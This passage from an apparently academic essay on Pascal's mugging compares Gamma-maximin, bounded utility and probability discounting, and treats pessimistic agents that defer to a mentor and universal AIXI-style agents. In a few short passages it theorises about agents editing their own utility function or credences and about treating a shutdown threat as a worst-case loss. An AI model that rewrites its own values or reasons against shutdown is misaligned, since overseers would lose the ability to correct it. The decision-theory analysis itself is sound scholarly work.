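| Exactly 10⁻¹⁶ | Refuse | Refuse |
| From 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴ | Refuse | Refuse |
| Exactly 10⁻⁶ | Refuse | Refuse |
| Exactly 10⁻⁴ | Pay | Pay |
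| From 0 to 10⁻³ | Refuse | Pay |

Under Gamma-maximin, the credence interval from 0 to 10⁻³ protects Pascal from a promise he would accept with a precise credence of 10⁻⁴, but it also makes him give in to a threat he would resist with a precise credence of 10⁻⁶. For the tiny probabilities in the usual muggings, only the limit on rewards protects him.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that leaves the least probable models of the world out of its worst-case calculations. The agent has an ordinary prior over models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it lists the models from most to least probable until the list covers more than a fraction β of the agent's total credence. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Rewards lie between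 0 and 1. The agent sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose for it, and it always does so when every policy has a worst-case expected reward of 0.

A mugger's story with a weight of 10⁻¹⁶ stays off the list unless β is extremely close to 1. But once a model is on the list, its weight no longer matters. For example, the mugger might threaten to reduce all the agent's future rewards to 0, while paying him would lower the agent's normal value from 0.60 to 0.59.

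| Option | If the mugger is lying | If the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Refuse | 0.60 | 0 |

If β is 95%, the pessimistic agent considers only the model in which the mugger is lying, so it refuses. If β is above 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, it also considers the model in which the threat is real. Refusing then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent pays. An agent using Gamma-maximin with an upper probability of 10⁻¹⁴ would refuse, because its expected loss from refusing would be far below 0.01. The pessimistic agent is more vulnerable because it treats any model it considers as if it could have probability 1.

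A mugger can't persuade the pessimistic agent with promises. As long as the agent's list of models includes one in which the mugger is lying and paying achieves nothing, paying has a lower worst-case value than refusing.

A designer could protect the agent from threats by choosing a lower β, but the agent would then also ignore genuine dangers of equally low weight. Cohen and Hutter want β to be high for exactly this reason. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers can't describe the event. The proof uses a model that matches the true environment until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterward. If that model has a prior weight of w, the probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

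1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is 10⁻¹⁶, a guarantee of 99% requires β to be within 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models and that a program with limited time and memory could recognize the event.

Paying an Operator of the Seventh Dimension would be unprecedented, and so would refusing one. If the agent's list of models includes one in which paying leads to zero reward forever and another in which refusing does, every available policy can have a worst-case value of 0. The agent then asks its mentor. That seems a sensible response to a mugger, but the mentor must still decide whether to pay. If the mentor pays and nothing terrible follows, the agent has a precedent for paying the next mugger.

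### Universal agents that treat silence as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer program can approximate in a certain way. Under its complexity prior, a mugger's story that takes 60 bits to describe has a weight of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹. The credal set can't reduce this weight to zero, because it only redistributes the probability that is missing when some programs stop making predictions.

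The effect of missing probability on the response to a threat depends on whether more is missing after refusing than after paying. Suppose the story has weight w, paying costs c, the missing probability is δ after either choice, and the threatened harm L is the worst possible outcome. The worst case assigns all the missing probability to that outcome, so the lower expectation is −(w + δ)L for refusing and −δL − (1 − δ)c for paying. The δL terms cancel, and the agent pays only if wL is greater than (1 − δ)c, which is almost the same condition as for a precise agent with credence w. But if an extra one-millionth of the probability is missing only after refusing, the agent treats it as a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome.

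How an agent interprets the missing probability can also reverse its choice. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. Rewards count for half as much with each step. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, with no further reward, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance about what follows, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step, since the environment has no lower reward, and the risky policy is worth 4/3. An agent that reasons this way would treat a threat to shut it down as a threat to give it the lowest reward it thinks possible.

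The design requires utility to be continuous, so events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to it. This limits a mugger who promises rewards in the distant future. Continuity also rules out offers that have no best time to accept. For example, an agent might receive 1 − 1/t for first taking an action at step t, with no penalty for delay. The agent should take the action eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

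These limits come from the utility function, not the credal set. Wyeth and Hutter add that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest there might be a better way to redistribute it.

### Whether an agent would edit its own credal set

An agent that gives in to muggers might try to escape them by editing its own utility function. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, which introduced the example of a paperclip-making machine that does this, gives three conditions under which a machine would usually want to make such a change. The machine must expect to do better by its old utility function, care how other agents treat it, and have a utility function that those agents can at least partly observe. A blackmailer who can see that the machine will never pay has little reason to threaten it.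 But blackmail is hard to define, and the machine should still be willing to make ordinary trades, such as paying a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95.

An agent using Gamma-maximin could get similar protection by lowering its upper probability. Suppose Pascal's upper probability for threats is 10⁻¹⁴ and he expects a mugger to threaten a loss of 10¹⁵ days. If he leaves this probability unchanged, he will give in and lose one day. If he lowers it enough to visibly commit himself to refusing, the mugger may stay away. Let s be the probability that the mugger threatens him anyway and means to carry out the threat if it is real. By Pascal's current credences, committing to refuse has a lower expectation of −10s days, which is better than losing one day only if s is below 10%. For a threat of 10¹⁸ days, s must be below 0.01%. If s is itself uncertain, Gamma-maximin uses its highest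 value, and the commitment is not worthwhile for a large enough threat unless that value is zero.

Pascal has no similar reason to widen his interval as protection against promises. If his lower probability makes a promise worth accepting, he thinks it is a good bargain and doesn't want to discourage the mugger from offering it.

Editing credences also has a drawback that a commitment to refuse threats does not, because Pascal uses the same credences to respond to real dangers. If he convinces himself that nobody could cause great harm, he may ignore a warning from someone trying to help him.

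Gamma-maximin gives Pascal a further motive to edit himself, even if no other agent can observe the change. Before the coin toss in the earlier example, the lower expectation is 0 for a plan to refuse and about −0.5 days for a plan to pay. But Pascal knows he will pay if the coin lands heads, so he would give up almost half a happy day in advance to lower his upper probability and make himself refuse. An expected utility maximizer has no such motive, because its choice after heads would match its plan. Nor does an agent that follows the updateless policy, since it would refuse without changing its beliefs.

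## The same muggings under bounded utility and under probability discounting

Two older defenses against the mugger don't use a credal set. One gives the agent a bounded utility function, so no outcome can matter more than a fixed amount. The other has the agent ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold.

### A limit on utility

Suppose Pascal's utility is currently zero and cannot exceed B. If his credence in the mugger's promise is p, the promised reward adds at most pB to the expected utility of paying. He therefore refuses every promise if pB is less than c, the value of his wallet. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and a wallet worth one happy day, he refuses if B is below 10¹⁶ happy days. If utility also has a lower bound of −B, he refuses every threat under the same condition.

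The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number. But Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that a very high bound leaves an agent as exposed as no bound. If B is 10²⁰ days, the largest promises are worth almost 10,000 days to Pascal, so he pays.

The main argument for a bound is that expected utility theory seems to require one. Kosonen shows that the standard axioms imply bounded utility. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends those axioms with money pumps, which are series of trades that lead an agent that violates an axiom to a sure loss. Gustafsson finds these arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but weaker for continuity. Tarsney points out that gambles with infinite expected utility violate continuity, among other principles. The case for a bound therefore rests partly on continuity, the axiom with the weakest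 defense.

### Choices near the limit

An agent whose utility is near its upper bound becomes extremely cautious. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone who would come very close to the bound with another 10¹⁰ years of happy life. One gamble gives this person 10¹⁰ happy years if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The person must choose the first gamble if the extra years add less utility than the extra second takes away.

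How close an agent is to the bound can also depend on things it can't affect. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives the example of an agent that is almost certain the world contains 10¹⁰ people, but assigns probability 10⁻¹⁸ to being alone in it. The agent can either add 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the world is big, or add one if it is alone. If 10¹⁰ lives are close enough to the bound, the agent must choose the option that adds one life. Barrett considers this worse than fanaticism, because the agent is pursuing a tiny probability of a tiny gain.

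The same effect makes some agents with bounded utility vulnerable to threats. Suppose an agent cares about every happy day in the world, and y happy days have a utility of 100,000y/(100,000 + |y|), which stays between −100,000 and 100,000. The mugger asks for one day and threatens an enormous loss.

| Happy days in the world | Utility of the day it gives up | Largest loss of utility from a threat | Probability at which a large enough threat succeeds |
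|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | About 200,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹⁴ | About 200,000 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |

With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the agent refuses in the first two cases but gives in to a threat of 10¹⁵ days in the third. When the world is already very good, one more day adds almost nothing to its utility, but a catastrophe still removes a great deal. Eight billion people live through 10¹² days in about four months, so the third case isn't far-fetched for an agent that counts everyone.

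Tarsney describes a related result for human extinction. An agent with bounded utility that expects a very good future is likely to prefer a tiny reduction in an already small risk of extinction over saving a life for certain. The saved life would probably improve a world that is already near the bound, so it adds little utility.

### Where to put the limit

A bound on the value of one person's happy days may be plausible, but a bound on the value of happy lives is harder to defend because it implies that some people's lives matter less just because many others exist. Barrett thinks a bound on the badness of suffering is even harder to accept. A defender can reply that every life has the same value and that the bound applies only to utility, which also reflects the agent's attitude to risk. But Kosonen shows that if the value of a world is the sum of the well-being in it, a bounded theory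 sometimes favors an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

The bound also has to suit the agent's other aims. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's estimate that future civilization could support at least 10⁵² lives. An agent that values such a future in proportion to its size needs a bound of at least 10⁵² lives. A mugger with a credibility of 10⁻³⁰ could then make an offer worth 10²² lives in expectation.

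Uncertainty about whether utility should be bounded causes a further problem. Suppose Pascal is 99% confident that his utility should be bounded and gives the remaining 1% to an unbounded function. If he measures both functions in happy days and weights them by his confidence, a promise of V days is worth at least 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁶ × V, so he must pay once V is slightly above 10¹⁸. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under this approach, an agent with any credence in a fanatical theory must itself be fanatical. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines the same problem for agents that are uncertain which moral theory is true, and considers bounded value functions among the remedies.

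### Ignoring small probabilities

In its simplest form, probability discounting has the agent ignore every outcome whose probability is below a threshold and maximize expected utility over the rest. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, and its best-known recent defenders are Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton. Monton adds that the agent can break ties by choosing an option that does at least as well as the others whatever happens.

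Barrett lists several proposed thresholds. The Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 in 1777, the Marquis de Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 in 1785, and Monton suggests 1 in two quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is below all three, so he refuses every promise and threat, whatever its size. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ and Monton's threshold, he would pay for a promise of 10¹⁸ days.

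The mugger can therefore succeed by becoming more credible. If he does something an honest Operator is ten times as likely to do as a liar, Pascal's credence rises to about 10⁻¹⁵ and he pays. Discounting has an advantage here over a lower probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, because Pascal's credence stays positive throughout and he ignores it only when making a decision.

Kosonen offers a story that makes discounting look reasonable. Every fifty years, Satan tosses a biased coin. On tails, everyone on Earth suffers terribly until the next toss. On heads, he creates so many happy planets that accepting the toss always maximizes expected utility. The chance of heads in any of the 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. Maximizing expected utility in this story almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture, although a common argument for it is that it almost certainly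 does best in the long run.

### How outcomes are divided

The simple rule's verdict depends on how finely the agent divides outcomes. Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of giving Pascal ten more years of life. If he counts those years as one outcome, he accepts the treatment. If he distinguishes 10¹⁶ equally likely ways the years could go, each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so he ignores all of them and the treatment seems worthless.

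Beckstead and Thomas propose a version that avoids this, called tail discounting. A payoff is in an option's right tail if the chance of getting that payoff or better is below the threshold, and in its left tail if the chance of getting that payoff or worse is below it. The agent compares expected values as if neither tail could occur, and uses the tails only to break ties. Dividing the ten years more finely now makes no difference. The mugger's reward is in the right tail of paying and his threatened harm is in the left tail of refusing, so Pascal refuses to pay in both muggings.

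But tail discounting is sensitive to prospects that have nothing to do with the mugger. Suppose Pascal has a 1% chance of receiving 10¹⁸ happy days in an afterlife, and that this can happen only if the mugger is lying. If Pascal pays, his total chance of receiving about 10¹⁸ days is slightly above 1%, so that payoff is no longer in the tail. Paying is then better by 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days, so he pays.

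Tail discounting also changes abruptly at the threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. Barrett replies that the threshold is vague, like the number of grains that make a heap, so we shouldn't expect to find the exact point where a probability becomes negligible. That is reasonable, but it leaves some offers without a clear verdict. If the threshold lies somewhere between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁴, Pascal doesn't know what to do with a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ and needs a further rule, as he did under maximality.

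### Money pumps and Cibinel's dilemma

Kosonen (2024) shows in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that probability discounting violates independence and continuity, and that money pumps can exploit these violations. Barrett illustrates the problem with two boxes and an unrealistically high threshold, which we can take to be just above 5%.

| Box | Winning, 5% | Winning, 5% | Losing, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
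| Risky | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

The agent ignores both of the 5% outcomes for Risky and values it at $20. Safe is worth $109, so the agent pays to have Safe instead of Risky. It then learns whether the boxes are winning or losing. If they are winning, Risky has an even chance of containing $1,000,000. If they are losing, Risky contains $20 and Safe contains $10. In both cases, the agent pays to switch to Risky, which it could have had for nothing.

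A mugger can produce a similar conflict. Suppose Pascal assigns a probability of 10⁻⁸ to the mugger performing some feat, and 10⁻¹⁶ to the mugger both performing it and being honest. The second probability is below Monton's threshold, so Pascal ignores it and plans not to pay even if he sees the feat. But if he does see it, his credence in the mugger's honesty rises to 10⁻⁸, which is above the threshold, and he pays for a promise of 10¹⁸ days. He would therefore give up a tiny amount in advance to avoid seeing the feat.

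Pietro Cibinel's dilemma concerns what an agent should discount. If it discounts extreme outcomes, as in tail discounting, it can still give up its wallet for a tiny increase in the chance of an afterlife. If it discounts small changes in probability instead, its preferences can form a loop. Barrett gives this example, again with a threshold that we can take to be just above 5%:

| Option | 90% | 5% | 5% |
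|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Medium | $1,000,050 | $1,000,050 | $50 |
| Hot | $1,000,100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that starts with Cold pays a little to switch to Medium, because it ignores the 5% chance of losing the million and counts only the extra $50. It pays to switch from Medium to Hot for the same reason. But switching from Hot back to Cold raises the chance of the million by 10 percentage points, which it can't ignore, so it pays a third time and ends up where it began. With Monton's threshold, the prize would have to be above about 10¹⁷ dollars for these trades to work. That would protect the agent from most swindlers, but not from a mugger who claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can promise a prize that large.

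### Barrett's defense of moderation

Barrett calls the rejection of fanaticism "moderation" and argues that none of these problems is a good reason to become a fanatic. Fanatics face a worse money pump. A fanatical agent with a ticket for a St. Petersburg game will pay a small amount to exchange it for a slightly better game played with a separate coin. Once it sees the result of the new game, it will pay any finite amount to change back. An agent that discounts small probabilities gives both games finite values, so it avoids this loss. Either agent could also avoid its losses by making a plan at the start and sticking to it.

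Barrett favors difference-making discounting. In each state, the agent subtracts what would have happened anyway from the result of each option, and then discounts the tails of the difference. Neither Pascal's chance of an afterlife nor distant galaxies then affect his response to the mugger.

The drawback is that the agent can choose stochastically dominated options. In the next example, the five states are equally likely, and we suppose the agent ignores probabilities of 20%.

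| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives that exist anyway | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The long shot and the safe option have the same chance of producing each total from 1 to 4. Otherwise, the total is 1,000 with the long shot and 5 with the safe option, so the long shot dominates. Difference-making discounting still selects the safe option. Barrett finds this acceptable, but admits that some people will prefer tail discounting, which never selects a dominated option.

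Barrett's argument gives a lot of weight to the intuition against fanaticism. Wilkinson warns that people reason badly about small probabilities, so a fanatic can say we should give up this intuition. Barrett answers that fanaticism also implies that some gambles are better than every prize they could yield, so the case against it doesn't rest on first impressions alone. A defender of bounded utility can accept all of this and still reject discounting, because bounded utility avoids the money pumps that affect both fanaticism and discounting. Barrett doesn't claim to have settled that question.

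### When background uncertainty makes a small chance count

Tarsney's theory requires an agent to reject only stochastically dominated options, and it treats the last table very differently. On this theory, the lives that exist anyway are a reason to take the long shot, and the agent's uncertainty about them determines which small probabilities it has to take seriously.

Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or losing one. It doesn't dominate doing nothing, which never loses a life. Now suppose the agent is very uncertain how much value the world already contains. For any total x, the gamble can raise the world's value to at least x if it would otherwise fall short by up to two lives, and can drop it below x if it would otherwise exceed x by less than one. If all totals near x are about equally likely, the gamble is about twice as likely to raise the total to at least x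 as to drop it below x. When that holds for every x, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

In one of Tarsney's examples, the agent is 95% confident that the existing value lies within 500 lives of zero. A gamble has a 50% chance of losing one life and a probability q of saving two. Its expected value is positive when q is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing when q is above about 25.2%, so the agent has almost no freedom to refuse it when its expected value is positive. If the gamble saves 2,000 lives instead, the two thresholds are 0.025% and about 0.3%. The agent may therefore refuse some long shots whose expected gains are up to about 12 times their expected losses.

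When an agent chooses between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number, the threshold is roughly 1/S, where S is the width of the narrowest range that the agent thinks has a 50% chance of containing the existing value. Tarsney thinks S should be at least a billion lives for anyone who cares about the total value in the universe. Such an agent may refuse many chances below one in a billion.

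If Pascal cares only about his own life and S is 10,000 days, he may refuse any promise with a probability below about 1 in 10,000. If he cares about everyone, he could have to pay for a large enough promise at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ once S is above about 10¹⁶ days. That is about 340 billion lifetimes of 80 years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the size of the universe. The thresholds for threats are the same under the distribution in Tarsney's example.

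Tarsney accepts that his theory may require some gambles that seem fanatical. He would conclude that those gambles are rationally required, because the case for rejecting dominated options is stronger than any intuition about the gambles. Like maximality, the theory never forbids paying when paying has the higher expected value.

### The approaches compared

The table applies four approaches to five cases. The imprecise agents assign the interval from 0 to 10⁻¹⁴ to the mugger being honest, and the other agents assign 10⁻¹⁶. Bounded utility runs from −100,000 to 100,000 days, with the agent starting near zero, and the discounting agent uses Monton's threshold. The promise and the threat are each 10¹⁸ days. The known chance is an honest lottery ticket that the agent gives up one day for, with a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of winning 10¹⁸ days. The sensible long shot is the warlord's medicine, which is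 worth 10¹² times what the agent gives up for it if it snows in Los Angeles. The probability of snow is about 10⁻¹⁰.

| Approach | Promise | Threat | Rising stakes | Known chances | Sensible long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise credences, Gamma-maximin | Refuse | Pay | Still refuses promises, but only because l is zero; pays larger threats | Buy | Accept |
| Imprecise credences, permissive rule | Either | Either | May still refuse, but only because l is zero | Buy | Accept |
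| Bounded utility | Refuse | Refuse | Still refuses | Decline | Decline |
| Probability discounting | Refuse | Refuse | Still refuses | Decline | Accept |

Bounded utility and probability discounting handle threats better than imprecise credences do, because they treat gains and losses alike. They also do better when stakes rise, since they don't need the lower probability to be zero. When the chances are known, agents with imprecise credences buy, as they did with the devil's tickets. Agents using the other two approaches decline, but those approaches make them timid.

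The bounded agent turns down the medicine because it can be worth at most 10⁻¹⁰ × 100,000 = 0.00001 times its cost. With a bound of 10¹², the agent would accept the medicine and still refuse the mugger, but it would also pay the man who promises to cast a spell if its best estimate for the spell is 10⁻¹⁰ too. The discounting agent pays for both the medicine and the spell. Only the imprecise agents can treat these two offers differently, since their intervals reflect the evidence for each.

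Imprecision is less helpful when the evidence for a worthwhile long shot is poor. Gamma-maximin forbids launching a missile that might stop an asteroid, but an agent who uses Monton's discounting threshold and has a precise credence of one in a billion that the missile will work can launch it. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* likewise argues that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most.

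### Combining the defenses

A designer can combine these devices. If utility lies between −B and B and the upper probability is below c/B, the bound alone makes every promise and threat fail, as it did for the agents with a fixed range of rewards.

Imprecision contributes more if the designer bounds utility only from below. Suppose Pascal's interval runs from 0 to 10⁻¹⁴, and nothing can reduce his utility by more than 10¹³ days. Under gamma-maximin, he refuses every promise because the lower probability is zero. He also refuses every threat, because the lower expectation of refusing is −0.1 days and paying loses him one day. Without an upper bound, he can still value very good outcomes in proportion to their size.

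This combination seems the most promising for a self-interested agent, but it relies on a lower bound on utility, the kind of bound that Beckstead and Thomas find least plausible. An agent whose utility is near the lower bound cares very little about additional suffering and will take extreme risks to avoid a bad outcome that is otherwise certain. The protection also fails if the agent has too much to lose. For example, an agent that values 10¹⁵ existing happy days in the world would pay to protect them, since the expected loss from a threat to destroy them is up to ten days. The agent also remains fanatical about good outcomes with known chances.

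Discounting can also be applied to each function in a credal set separately. Suppose Pascal does this with Monton's threshold, and his interval runs from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴. He then discounts the mugger's claim to zero under the functions at the bottom, so Gamma-maximin requires him to refuse every promise, although none of his functions assigns the claim zero. If the mugger then performs a feat that is 10¹⁰ times as likely from an honest Operator, the interval moves to roughly 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴, which is entirely above the threshold, and Pascal will pay for a promise of more than about 10¹⁰ days. Discounting therefore removes the dogmatism that made a lower probability of zero hard to accept, and the credal set still lets him distinguish snow from spells. But even before the feat, he gives in to a threat of 10¹⁵ days, because the functions at the top of his original interval are above the threshold.

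He could resist the threat by ignoring any claim unless every function puts its probability above the threshold. He would then ignore both promises and threats until the evidence for them improved. But he would also ignore a robber pointing a possibly loaded gun if his probability that the robber will fire ranged from 0 to 90%.
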